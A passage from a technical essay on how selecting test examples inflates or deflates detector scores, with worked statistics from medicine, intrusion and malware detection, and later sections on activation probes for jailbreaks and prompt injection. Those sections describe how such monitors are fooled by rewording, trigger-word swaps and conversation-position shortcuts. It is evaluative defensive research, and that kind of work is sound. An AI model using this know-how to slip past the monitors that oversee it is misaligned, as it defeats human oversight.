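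A cleaner comparison keeps the classifier fixed and changes only the test set. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024) did this with a pedestrian detector in *Ambiguous Annotations*. They used a model to estimate how strongly human labellers would disagree about whether each figure was a person, and removed the most ambiguous figures from the test images. Every measure of performance improved. The removed figures were disproportionately people who were partly hidden, whom a driver-assistance system also needs to detect.

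### Selecting test examples for a misuse detector

Suppose a detector gives malicious requests an average score of 1.5 and benign requests an average score of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. On a random sample, the AUC is Φ(1.5/√2), or 0.86.

A researcher now builds a test set by judging how suspicious each request looks. She keeps the half of the malicious requests that look most suspicious and the half of the benign ones that look least suspicious, and discards the rest as unclear. She never sees the detector's scores. But she and the detector respond to much of the same wording, so within each class her judgement has a correlation of 0.7 with the score. The effect on the AUC follows in four steps:

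1. Express her judgement in standard deviations from the class average. The whole class has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, while the upper half of a normal distribution has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.36.
2. Because the correlation is 0.7, selection raises the average malicious score by 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.56 and lowers the average benign score by the same amount. The gap between the classes grows from 1.5 to 2.62.
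3. The spread shrinks. Her judgement accounts for 0.7² = 0.49 of the variance in scores, and selection cuts this part to 0.49 × 0.36 = 0.18. The other 0.51 stays the same, so the new variance is 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.83.
4. The separation d′ is now 2.62 / 0.83, or about 3.2, and the AUC is Φ(3.2/√2), or 0.99.

Step 4 treats the selected scores as normally distributed, although selection makes them slightly skewed. An exact calculation also gives 0.99.

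Next, a new attack family appears, with scores that average only 0.5. The table compares the detector's results on known attacks and on the new family, first with all examples and then with only the selected halves. The detection rates account for the skew.

| Test set | AUC | Detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, all examples | 0.86 | 20% |
| Known attacks, selected halves | 0.99 | 82% |
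| New family, all examples | 0.64 | 3% |
| New family, selected halves | 0.92 | 38% |

The researcher reported 0.99 as the figure for known attacks, but it was inflated because it covered only the easy half of them. A random sample of known attacks would have given her the correct figure, 0.86. It would not have revealed the further drop to 0.64, which occurred because the classifier transferred poorly to new attacks.

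The last row contains both errors. If she holds out the new family but selects examples as before, she may well conclude from the AUC of 0.92 that the detector handles new attacks.

Selection also puts the threshold in the wrong place. A threshold that flags 1% of the selected benign requests will flag about 10% of ordinary ones. The detector will catch 58% of known attacks, not 82%.

This selection is stronger than the average in medicine. With the threshold halfway between the classes, sensitivity and specificity both rise from 77% to 95%, an RDOR of about 27. A correlation of about one third between judgement and score would be enough to produce the RDOR of 3.0 that Lijmer and colleagues found, and would raise the AUC from 0.86 to 0.93.

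### When only some cases have labels

A test set can be selective even if nobody discards any cases, because some cases never get a label. A hospital learns the result of a laboratory test only if a doctor orders it. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) simulated the effect of missing labels with 10,000 cases and a model that gave each case its true probability of being positive. With all labels available, the AUC was 0.84, and sensitivity and specificity were both 75%.

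They then hid some of the labels. When easy cases, those far from the model's decision boundary, were the most likely to keep their labels, the AUC on the labelled cases was 0.91 and sensitivity and specificity were both 85%. When hard cases were the most likely to keep their labels, the AUC was 0.68 and sensitivity and specificity were both 63%. In both simulations, the model's predicted probabilities still matched how often cases turned out positive. Checking a detector's probabilities against outcomes would therefore not reveal this kind of selection.

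By contrast, hiding the labels of a random half of the positives left the AUC at 0.84, but the share of alarms that were correct appeared to fall from 75% to 61%. An AUC can stay accurate when a test set has the wrong mix of malicious and benign examples, provided that the examples within each class are typical.

Corbin and colleagues corrected the estimates by inverse-probability weighting, which counts each labelled case in proportion to how many similar cases it stands for. Suppose a detector classifies 95% of 1,000 clear requests and 65% of 1,000 borderline ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 80%. If reviewers label 800 of the clear requests and 200 of the borderline ones, the accuracy on the labelled requests is 89%. A clear request had an 80% chance of a label and gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. A borderline one had a 20% chance and gets a weight of 5. The weighted accuracy is

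(760 × 1.25 + 130 × 5) / (800 × 1.25 + 200 × 5) = 1,600 / 2,000 = 80%

In the simulations, weighting brought the AUC back to 0.84 in both the easy and the hard case.

The correction depends on knowing how likely each case was to be labeled. Corbin and colleagues set these probabilities themselves, but a researcher who inherits a dataset has to estimate them. Cases with small probabilities get large weights, so a few of them can dominate the result. Weighting cannot account for cases that had no chance of being labeled, so the correction does not work for a test set from which someone removed every unclear example, or for attack families that nobody has collected.

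Using a model can change the cases available to evaluate it. Corbin and colleagues trained models to predict the results of three common laboratory tests, so that doctors could skip tests with predictable results. If doctors do skip them, the easy cases disappear from the records. In a simulation, the AUC on the remaining cases was up to 20% below the true AUC, and a hospital might have abandoned a model that was working well. They propose withholding a small random share of the alerts, for example 5%, and giving the resulting cases a weight of 20.

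Operators of a misuse detector have a similar gap in their records if reviewers look only at flagged requests, because the operators never find out what the detector missed. They could also send reviewers a small random sample of unflagged requests and weight those in the same way.

### Consecutive patients

The standard remedy in medicine is to enrol patients before anyone knows whether they have the disease. In a consecutive series, researchers take every patient a doctor suspects of having the disease, in order of arrival, and give each one both the new test and the best available diagnostic procedure. The series then includes borderline cases and patients with similar illnesses in roughly the proportions that doctors see. *Spectrum bias*, an entry in the Catalog of Bias, recommends consecutive recruitment where possible and otherwise an explicit description of the mix of cases.

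The statistical evidence for this remedy is weaker than the reasoning behind it. In the analysis by Rutjes and colleagues, studies with nonconsecutive patients had an RDOR of 1.5 compared with studies of consecutive patients. But the RDOR was 1.7 (0.9 to 3.2) for studies that took a random sample of eligible patients, which should be just as representative, and 0.9 for studies that did not describe their sampling. Rutjes and colleagues add that nonconsecutive recruitment can raise or lower measured accuracy. Early studies may raise it by leaving out complicated patients, and researchers may lower it by leaving out obvious cases when the definitive procedure is expensive or invasive.

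Results from a consecutive series also apply only to the setting where the researchers recruited the patients. *The architecture of diagnostic research* (Sackett and Haynes, 2002) reports that, among more than 2,000 patients, the physical signs of appendicitis had a specificity of 89% in general practice but 16% on hospital wards. General practitioners had used the same signs to decide whom to refer, so most patients without appendicitis who reached the ward had them too. A misuse detector would lose specificity in the same way if it received only requests that a similar detector had already flagged.

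For misuse detectors, a consecutive series would be a run of real traffic in which reviewers label every request. When attacks are rare, reviewers may have to read a thousand requests to find one attack.

For rare diseases, medical researchers can use a cheaper design, the nested case-control study, which samples cases and controls from a full series of suspected patients. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* tested this design on a series of patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. Test accuracy, averaged over 100 simulated samples, was close to that in the full series. Sampling cases and controls separately is therefore harmless as long as both come from the same group of suspected patients.

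This design saves money when the new test is expensive and the diagnoses are already known. With misuse detectors, scoring a request is cheap and the expense is in labeling it reliably. Operators could instead score all the traffic, have reviewers label every high-scoring request and a known random fraction of the rest, and apply the weighting described above.

### Case-control studies as a cheap first test

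Sackett and Haynes defend studies of clear-cut cases as the first phase of research on a new test, when researchers ask only whether results differ between people known to have the disease and people known not to have it. Such a study is quick and relatively cheap, and if it finds no difference, researchers can skip the more expensive phases. A test that can't tell severe cases from healthy people is unlikely to pick out early cases among people with similar complaints.

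They illustrate the phases with the hormone BNP. Researchers at a British hospital compared levels of a BNP precursor in normal people and in patients with various heart conditions. The two ranges did not overlap, which corresponds to an AUC of 1. A Belgian group then chose the cut-off that best separated patients with severe heart dysfunction from normal people, again with very encouraging results. In a later phase, general practitioners referred 126 patients with suspected heart failure, about a third of whom had the dysfunction. At one cut-off, the test caught 88% of those patients but had a specificity of only 34%. The investigators concluded that routine measurement was unlikely to improve diagnosis.

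The early BNP studies did no harm as long as nobody used them to claim that the test would work in practice. In *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005) similarly consider spectrum effects a possible advantage early on, but want the final evaluation to resemble, as closely as possible, a study of ordinary patients with suspected disease.

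*A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* describes how a case-control study can be used to decide whether to run a larger study. With equal numbers of cases and controls, a small sample is enough, whereas a study of the general population needs a large one when the disease is rare. Sometimes a case-control study is the only practical option. In *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies*, Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues explain that they used this design to evaluate hearing screening for children starting school because so few of them had hearing loss.

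Many tests still have little evidence beyond this first phase. *Biomarkers in Gastric Cancer*, a 2026 review, rated 8 of 17 accuracy studies as having a high risk of bias in patient selection, almost always because they compared people who had established cancer to healthy volunteers. One of the studies recruited its controls from hospital staff who came in for occupational health checks.

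## Network-intrusion and malware test sets chosen by difficulty or agreement

Security researchers have millions of network records or thousands of suspicious files, too many to judge one by one, so they often use other programs to select which examples to keep. Some selection rules leave mostly easy cases, which produces the same spectrum bias as in the medical studies, where researchers choose which patients to enrol. Others leave mostly hard cases, so the detector scores lower than it would in use.

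### Grading intrusion records with 21 classifiers

An intrusion detector examines network connections and flags those that look like attacks. From 1999 on, researchers mostly tested such detectors on KDD Cup 99, a dataset of traffic simulated to resemble that of Air Force bases. Each record describes one connection by 41 features, such as the number of failed logins, and carries the label "normal" or the name of an attack. The training data contain 24 types of attack, and the test data include 14 types that are absent from the training data.

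Researchers reported detection rates of about 98% at a 1% false-alarm rate, yet few commercial products used their methods. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues (2009), in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, looked for the reason in the data. About 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. Two attacks that flood a machine with traffic made up over 71% of the test set. Removing the duplicates lowered the share of attacks in the test data from 81% to 38%.

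They then graded the difficulty of each record:

1. Draw three random subsets of 50,000 records from the training data.
2. Train seven standard learning methods on each subset, which gives 21 classifiers.
3. Run all 21 on every training and test record.
4. Count how many classify the record correctly, from 0 to 21.

All 21 classifiers correctly classified 98% of the training records and 87% of the test records. Many researchers had drawn both their training and their test samples from the training portion, where almost any method classifies about 98% of records correctly.

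To build a harder test set, Tavallaee and colleagues sampled the small groups of difficult records at the highest rates. They kept 90% of the records in a group that made up 10% of the distinct records, but only 17% of those in a group that made up 83%.

| Classifiers that were right | Distinct test records | Records kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 589 | 585 |
| 6–10 | 847 | 838 |
| 11–15 | 3,540 | 3,378 |
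| 16–20 | 7,845 | 7,049 |
| 21 | 64,468 | 10,694 |

The 22,544 kept records form KDDTest+. Leaving out the records in the last row gives an even harder set of 11,850 records, called KDDTest−21. The University of New Brunswick distributes the reduced data under the name NSL-KDD.

These counts are enough to estimate how much the selection alone lowers accuracy, with the classifiers and attacks unchanged. For example, each record in the row "16–20" was classified correctly by 16 to 20 of the 21 classifiers. Adding up the correct answers across all rows puts the classifiers' average accuracy between 94% and 97% on the distinct test records, between 80% and 90% on KDDTest+, and between 62% and 82% on KDDTest−21.

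Tavallaee and colleagues also retrained the seven methods on a fifth of the reduced training data. Only the support vector machine did better on KDDTest+ than on the original test set, where its accuracy was 65%. It had misclassified one record that occurs very often in the original data and only once in KDDTest+. Removing duplicate records therefore corrected a distortion, and this effect was separate from that of selecting records by difficulty.

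Tavallaee and colleagues wanted the harder sets to produce a wider range of scores, because methods are hard to compare when they all score between 86% and 100%. They concede that the data may not represent real networks. Low accuracy on KDDTest+ also doesn't measure how well a detector handles new attacks, because the difficult records can include unusual examples of known attacks and of normal traffic. A researcher would need to report the detection rate on the 14 new attack types separately to measure that.

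Researchers still use NSL-KDD. *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2025) lists three studies in which random forests (combinations of many decision trees) scored 73.8%, 95.3% and 98.3% on it. The choice of test records could explain much of this range, since records drawn at random from the training data are far easier to classify than those in KDDTest+.

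### Malware samples on which antivirus engines agree

Researchers usually take their malware labels from antivirus programs, which often disagree. Bayer and colleagues, who had built a tool that groups malware into families, ran six antivirus programs on 14,212 samples. They tested their tool only on the 2,658 samples on which a majority of the programs agreed, leaving out the other 81%.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2010), in *On Challenges in Evaluating Malware Clustering*, suspected that the remaining samples were the easy ones. A sample that several companies assign to the same family is probably typical of it, while a well-disguised one may get a different name from each company.

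All the samples in this task are malicious, and the tool has to work out which belong together. To score it, evaluators match each group the tool forms with the antivirus family that it overlaps most. Precision is the share of all samples that lie in these overlaps. Recall is the same share when the matching starts from the families. The F-measure combines them:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

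The tool by Bayer and colleagues had a precision of 0.984 and a recall of 0.930, for an F-measure of 0.956.

Li and colleagues knew of no accepted way to test their suspicion directly, so they ran three plagiarism detectors on the same 2,658 samples. The detectors record the calls that software makes to the operating system while it runs, and look for similar sequences. Their designers had not considered the tricks malware authors use, so a good result would suggest that the samples were easy. The detectors' F-measures were 0.943, 0.952 and 0.960, about the same as the specialised tool's.

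They then repeated the experiment on a new dataset. From 5,121 randomly chosen samples in a public malware collection, they kept the 1,114 that their software could process and that four antivirus programs all placed in the same family. The specialised tool scored only 0.630 on these, and the two plagiarism detectors they could run scored 0.613 and 0.609. If agreement selects easy samples, at least one of the methods should have done well on this dataset too.

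Li and colleagues had recorded the behaviour of the new samples with different software, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With that software, the two plagiarism detectors still scored 0.933 and 0.946 on the samples from the first dataset that it could process. Li and colleagues point instead to the sizes of the families. Two families made up 48.5% and 27% of the samples in the first dataset, while the largest family in the second made up only 14%.

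A program that puts all samples in one group, without examining any of them, has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the largest family's share of the dataset, so its F-measure depends only on that share. It scores 0.65 on the first dataset and 0.25 on the second. The 0.65 is slightly higher than the specialised tool's F-measure on the second dataset. When Li and colleagues cut the two largest families in the first dataset to 200 samples each, the tool's F-measure fell from 0.956 to 0.815.

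They consider their original question unresolved. The plagiarism detectors' success supports the suspicion for the first dataset, but the second dataset shows that samples that antivirus programs agree on are not always easy. A more direct test would be to have analysts label a random sample of the 11,554 cases that Bayer and colleagues left out, and then run the tool on them.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

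Malware authors release many variants of the same program. Random cross-validation spreads these variants over all the folds, so a test sample often has a similar variant in the training data. In use, a detector must also classify families that appeared after it was trained.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured what this does to reported scores, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They set three rules for a realistic test:

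- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- The benign and malicious apps must come from the same period.
- The share of malware in the test data must match the share in use, which they put at about 10% for Android, based on estimates between 6% and 18.8%.

The rule about matching periods prevents a classifier from using the apps' age as a shortcut. If the malicious apps are older than the benign ones, the classifier can tell the two apart by looking for newer Android functions that the older apps could not have used.

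They tested two well-known detectors. DREBIN is a linear support vector machine that uses features such as the permissions an app requests. MaMaDroid is a random forest that uses patterns in the order of function calls. They scored both detectors with F1, which has the same formula as the F-measure above, but here precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the detection rate. The training and test data each contained 10% malware.

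| Test procedure | F1, DREBIN | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Testing on apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Most errors in the realistic test were missed malware. Averaged over the 24 test months, DREBIN detected 48% of the malicious apps and MaMaDroid 20%. About three quarters of their alarms were correct.

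The share of malware in the data had an equally large effect. MaMaDroid's developers had reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware. Pendlebury and colleagues trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from later years, with 90% malware in both sets, and still got 0.96. But a program that flags every app would get 0.95 on that test data, because its precision would be 0.9 and its recall 1. With 10% malware, it would get 0.18.

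An unrealistic share of malware inflates the score for the population the score is meant to describe. Random cross-validation leads to a different error. Pendlebury and colleagues accept it as an estimate of performance on apps like those in the training data, provided that the periods and the share of malware are right. The 0.91 for DREBIN can therefore be accurate for apps from 2014 to 2016 but of little use for predicting how a detector trained in 2014 will perform a year later.

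Testing in time order also changed which detector performed best. A neural network that used DREBIN's features performed about as well as DREBIN in cross-validation, but averaged 0.64 over the 24 months, compared with DREBIN's 0.58. A developer going by the best published figures would have chosen MaMaDroid, which did worst of the three.

A two-year test without updates underestimates how well a detector performs for an operator who retrains it. Each month, Pendlebury and colleagues labelled the 1% of apps the detector was least certain about, 709 in all, and retrained on them. This raised DREBIN's average F1 from 0.58 to 0.71 and MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.46. With labels for all 71,988 test apps, the averages were 0.82 and 0.68.

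The later apps in a time-ordered test include variants of old families, new families and benign apps with new functions. Any of these can cause errors, so the test does not isolate new attacks. Evaluators who want to know how a detector handles new families have to hold out whole families.

Pendlebury and colleagues also selected apps by agreement among antivirus engines. They counted an app as benign if no engine flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. They excluded apps with one to three flags, about 13% of the collection, because including them under either label could disadvantage detectors designed for a different threshold. But a detector in use has to classify doubtful apps too, so even the scores of 0.58 and 0.32 may be somewhat too high.

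Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study, under the same title, to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They again found that performance could fall by up to 50% once they removed the biases. Windows programs and PDF files changed less over time, so the drop on Android is a poor guide to other kinds of malware.

### Removing what a reference model finds easy

Researchers who study language models have also run into test sets on which every model does well. One response is adversarial filtering, which removes the examples that a chosen reference model finds easy. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, applied a version of it to four language tasks. Two of the tasks ask how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it, and the other two are multiple-choice questions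 that need common sense. The procedure is:

1. Train the reference model on part of the training data, and use it to turn every example into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on these lists, each on a different random part of the training data.
3. Remove the test examples that at least a set share of the simple classifiers get right, and the easiest training examples as well.
4. Repeat with the remaining examples until a round removes only a few.

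Phang and colleagues filtered test sets with each of 18 reference models in turn and tested all 18 on each filtered set. On one sentence task, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest reference model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%.

The filtered sets were harder, but the models' ranking depended on which reference model had done the filtering. A model usually fell several places when the filter used the same underlying model, and never rose. The same effect can occur with two equally accurate detectors. Suppose A and B are each 90% accurate, misclassifying 100 of 1,000 requests, and 40 of these errors are the same. On a test set of the 100 requests that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 60%. On the 100 that B got wrong, the scores are reversed.

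KDDTest−21 may be unfair in a similar way, although only one of the 21 classifiers had to misclassify a record for it to be included. Tavallaee and colleagues graded the records with seven learning methods and then tested those same methods. A new method that misclassifies different records would have an advantage on this test set, even if it were no more accurate overall.

Filtering also raised the share of disputed examples. Five people had labelled each test example in the two sentence tasks, and the stronger the reference model, the less they agreed on the remaining examples. Some of those examples may be truly difficult, while others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. Antivirus voting has the opposite effect because it removes disputed samples.

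Phang and colleagues do not reject the approach. They point out that some reshuffling is expected when all models score close to chance, because a few examples then determine the ranking. They also think disputed examples can be valuable if models have to predict the distribution of people's answers instead of a single correct answer. Combining several different reference models might make the filter fairer, but it would require more resources and still favour disputed examples.

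### Why neither selection estimates performance in use

Accuracy in use depends on how well a detector does on each kind of case and how common each kind is. Selecting by difficulty changes the second of these. Take a detector that correctly classifies 99% of the intrusion records that all 21 classifiers got right, and 60% of the others. Its accuracy on different selections from the KDD test data would be:

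| Test set | Share of records that all 21 got right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only records that all 21 got right | 100% | 99.0% |
| Original test set, with copies | 87% | 93.8% |
| Distinct records | 83% | 92.5% |
| KDDTest+ | 47% | 78.5% |
| KDDTest−21 | 0% | 60.0% |

Inverse-probability weighting, which Corbin and colleagues used for missing labels, can undo this selection for KDDTest+. Counting each easy record about six times and each of the others about once brings the 78.5% back to 92.5%. The method can't correct KDDTest−21, because that set has no easy records left to weight.

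But 92.5% is the accuracy on simulated traffic with the copies removed. If 99% of the connections in a real network were easy to classify, the same detector would be 98.6% accurate there.

A low score on a hard test set is not a safe lower limit on a detector's score for new attacks either, because the classifiers that graded the records could only grade attacks already collected. A new attack may look so much like an old one that the detector catches it almost every time, or so much like normal traffic that it gets through every time.

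## Malicious-prompt probes trained on one pair of datasets

Developers of jailbreak detectors often take their malicious prompts from one public dataset and their benign prompts from another, which gives a probe many shortcuts to learn. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on such pairs and then tested them on other datasets. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the training datasets but missed most of the prompts in some unseen malicious datasets.

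### From 99% to 42%

Wang and colleagues used seven malicious and five benign datasets, with at most 500 prompts from each. They ran each prompt through a language model and recorded the activations at the last token. These models process text from left to right, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt. They then trained a support vector machine on the activations from one malicious and one benign dataset. The language models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

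The table shows results for probes trained on BeaverTailsEval, a set of harmful questions, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The unseen dataset, AdvBench, contains only harmful instructions, so accuracy on it is the detection rate.

| Model | Accuracy on training datasets, first layer | AdvBench detected, first layer | Accuracy on training datasets, last layer | AdvBench detected, last layer |
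|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.2% | 24.0% | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.9% | 23.3% | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1% | 32.5% | 99.6% | 43.4% |

On HarmBench, another purely malicious dataset, the Llama probe detected only 29.0%.

A probe on a model's first layer correctly classifies 94% to 98% of prompts from the training datasets, even though the model has barely begun to combine words into meanings at that point. High accuracy on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects intent.

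Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned shortcuts, namely typical ways of phrasing an instruction and trigger words such as "bomb". They support this with three controlled tests.

### Counting words

The first test replaced the probe with a classifier that uses only how often words and short word sequences occur in a prompt. This classifier did nearly as well as the probes on prompts from the training datasets.

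Training a classifier on word counts alone is a simple check on any test set. If it scores high, a probe's high score on the same data is not evidence that the probe detects anything beyond word choice. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak data. On sentiment data, where a phrase like "not bad" is positive, it reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that used activations.

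However, two classifiers can get the same score for different reasons, so the check doesn't prove that the probe counts words. Comparing the two on unseen datasets is more informative, but Wang and colleagues compared them only on the training datasets. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares a probe and a word-count classifier on unseen datasets, after training both on synthetic conversations. The word-count classifier did significantly worse, so that probe had learned something that word counts could not supply.

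Classifiers can also use shortcuts other than words. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied attacks in which someone hides instructions in an email or file that an AI agent will read. They trained a classifier on seven numbers, four for the position in the conversation and three for the lengths of the texts. It had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it was trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. Holding out whole applications did not expose the shortcut because the benchmark's designers had built them all the same way, with attacks at predictable moments.

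### Harmless rewrites and alarming words

For the second test, Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the harmful terms in malicious prompts with harmless, similar-sounding ones, such as "bomb" with "book", while keeping the grammar and length the same. A probe that recognises harm should classify the rewritten prompts as benign, but probes using Gemma's activations did so for only about 23% to 30% of them. Accuracy recovered to 82.7% on prompts whose instructions a language model had rephrased without changing their meaning.

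The low figures suggest that phrasing alone can trigger an alarm. However, the language model had instructions to remove the harmful terms while preserving the meaning, so some rewritten prompts may still have been harmful. The substitutions also produce odd sentences, such as one about laundering clothes instead of money, that resemble neither class in the training data.

The third test used benign questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a stuck computer program. The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of them. These questions are hard negatives, so the figures are far higher than the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes that monitor a text as the model processes it also often flag harmless professional questions containing sensitive biological terms.

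### A shifted threshold or a lost ranking

Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold but not AUC. A probe that detects 41.7% of AdvBench may no longer separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, or it may still generally score harmful prompts higher and only need a lower threshold.

How much ranking ability a detection rate implies depends on the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, which varies with the benign prompts used. If both classes have normally distributed scores with equal spread, the two Llama results correspond to the following AUCs:

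| False-alarm rate on unseen benign prompts | AUC if 41.7% are detected (AdvBench) | AUC if 29.0% are detected (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.58 |

If the probe raises few false alarms, it can still rank malicious prompts above benign ones well even when its accuracy appears to collapse. Accuracy below 50% on a purely malicious dataset doesn't mean that the probe is worse than guessing, because a detector with a very high threshold would score close to zero there whatever its AUC.

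The same doubt applies to the harmless rewrites. Kale and Vishwanath ran a similar comparison and did report the AUC. They paired each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the hidden instructions. At the default threshold, probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of the twins, yet the median AUC for attacks against twins was 0.87. The probes had learned part of the real difference between attacks and twins, but the default threshold was poorly placed to separate them.

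In other experiments, ranking got worse too. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested harmfulness scores computed from activations on jailbreaks, paraphrases and translations that kept the harmful intent. The AUC was 0.985 on familiar data, but its average over the altered data was between 0.55 and 0.75, depending on the method, and changing the threshold cannot repair that loss. Smaller changes to the data affect only the threshold. The threshold can also fail on benign prompts alone. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), one detector's false-alarm rate on real users' prompts was more than twice the intended rate.

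*The Illusion of Intent* reports the most extreme result, an AUC that fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. This is far worse than chance and means that the probe almost always scored malicious prompts lower than benign ones, perhaps because the removal left them with fewer suspicious words. The drop is strong evidence that the probe depended on vocabulary, but a malicious request may no longer be malicious without those words, and a low score would then be correct.

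### What a second training dataset changes

Wang and colleagues also replaced the support vector machine with logistic regression and a small neural network, and compared first, middle and last layers. None of these changes prevented the collapse, and the researchers conclude that probes inherently learn superficial patterns. But they trained every variant on one malicious dataset and one benign dataset, which makes shortcuts easiest to learn.

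Suppose malicious and benign training prompts differ on average by 2 standard deviations on a feature that reflects intent, and by 4 on a feature that reflects the style of the malicious dataset. The features are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 1 within each dataset. The best linear classifier weights each feature by its gap divided by its average variance within the two classes, so style gets twice the weight of intent. This classifier is 99% accurate on the training datasets, compared with 84% for one that uses intent alone, so training for accuracy favors using style.

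Adding a second malicious dataset of the same size that lacks the style reduces the average gap in style between the classes to 2 and raises the average variance of style within the classes from 1 to 3. The weight of style therefore falls to a third of the weight of intent. The table compares the two classifiers on a third malicious dataset, which also lacks the style.

| Malicious training data | Accuracy on training datasets | AUC on the new dataset | Detection rate on the new dataset at a 1% false-alarm rate |
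|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset | 99% | 0.74 | 8% |
| Two datasets, one without the style | 88% | 0.91 | 33% |

The better detector scores lower on its own training datasets, so a developer who looks only at in-distribution accuracy will pick the wrong one. This case is simpler than real data, where a new dataset's own style may happen to look malicious or benign to the probe.

Kale and Vishwanath tested the effect of training data by keeping the same classifier and adding two kinds of matched negatives: clean runs of the same tasks, including the twins, and "look-alikes", which are harmless notices formatted like an attack. They also added attacks without that formatting. In applications the probe was trained on, the share of twins flagged fell from 59% to 17%, and the share of look-alikes flagged fell from 95% to 11%. The AUC against twins rose from 0.92 to 0.98. The standard test did not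 show this improvement, because both versions scored near 1.00 on it.

At least for hidden instructions, this is hard to reconcile with the claim that shortcuts are inherent to probing. The remedy worked less well in new applications. False alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold the new probe caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt

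Wang and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether each prompt was harmful. The models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in four datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The cases in those datasets are fairly clear-cut, but the models evidently had information that the probes did not use.

*Prompted to Discriminate*, published in October 2026 by Elad David and Max Fomin of the security company Zenity, describes a monitoring system that adds a short instruction after the user's message. The instruction tells the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. A probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction. The system then discards the instruction so that it doesn't affect the model's answer to the user. The instruction is only 29 tokens long, so it adds little computation.

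David and Fomin used 13 public benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and tested probes on each one after training them without it. They compared the malicious prompts in each benchmark with one shared pool of benign prompts. The table gives results for a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Unseen benchmark | AUC, no instruction | AUC, with instruction | Detection rate at 1% false alarms, no instruction | Detection rate at 1% false alarms, with instruction |
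|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.98 | 1.00 | 78% | 94% |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 0.91 | 24% | 45% |
| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks) | 0.92 | 0.96 | 18% | 43% |
| deepset (prompt injections) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 6% | 31% |
| Mean of all nine | 0.90 | 0.94 | 31% | 51% |

Even without the added instruction, this probe ranks AdvBench almost perfectly. The poor result on AdvBench in the earlier study is therefore probably due in large part to the single training pair and the fixed threshold. On HarmBench, the AUC of 0.81 indicates that ranking is worse too. The two studies differ in more than their training data. David and Fomin also advise relying more on the differences between instructions than on the absolute values, because the scores in each comparison come from several separately trained probes.

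The instruction raised the average AUC by 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma, but only 0.6 for Qwen, which started higher. To find out which part of the instruction helped, David and Fomin replaced "malicious" and "benign" with the meaningless labels "A" and "B". The AUC rose almost as much for Llama and Gemma. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, Llama's detection rate was 20 points higher with the real labels than with no instruction, and 8 points lower with the meaningless labels.

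The test with meaningless labels answers only part of the objection about trigger words. David and Fomin argue that it answers the objection because the gain persists when the instruction contains no attack vocabulary. But the instruction is identical for every prompt, so its wording could never have separated the classes. The users' prompts still contain trigger words, and the probe may respond to them. Running a word-count classifier on the same held-out benchmarks would show how much of the AUC these words can account for. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe recognises harmfulness.

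The test data are public benchmarks, not live traffic, despite the phrase "in the wild" in the paper's subtitle. A low false-alarm rate on ordinary instructions may not hold for security professionals or biologists, whose legitimate questions contain the words that set off the probes in the earlier tests. David and Fomin leave multi-turn conversations and records of agents using tools to future work.

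At a strict threshold, the probes still miss almost all attacks of some kinds. On mosscap, a benchmark of attempts to make a model leak secrets or ignore its instructions, the Gemma probe had an AUC of 0.92 with the added instruction but detected only 3.8% of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The Qwen probe had an AUC of 0.90 and detected 0.5%, less than the 1% that random flagging would catch.

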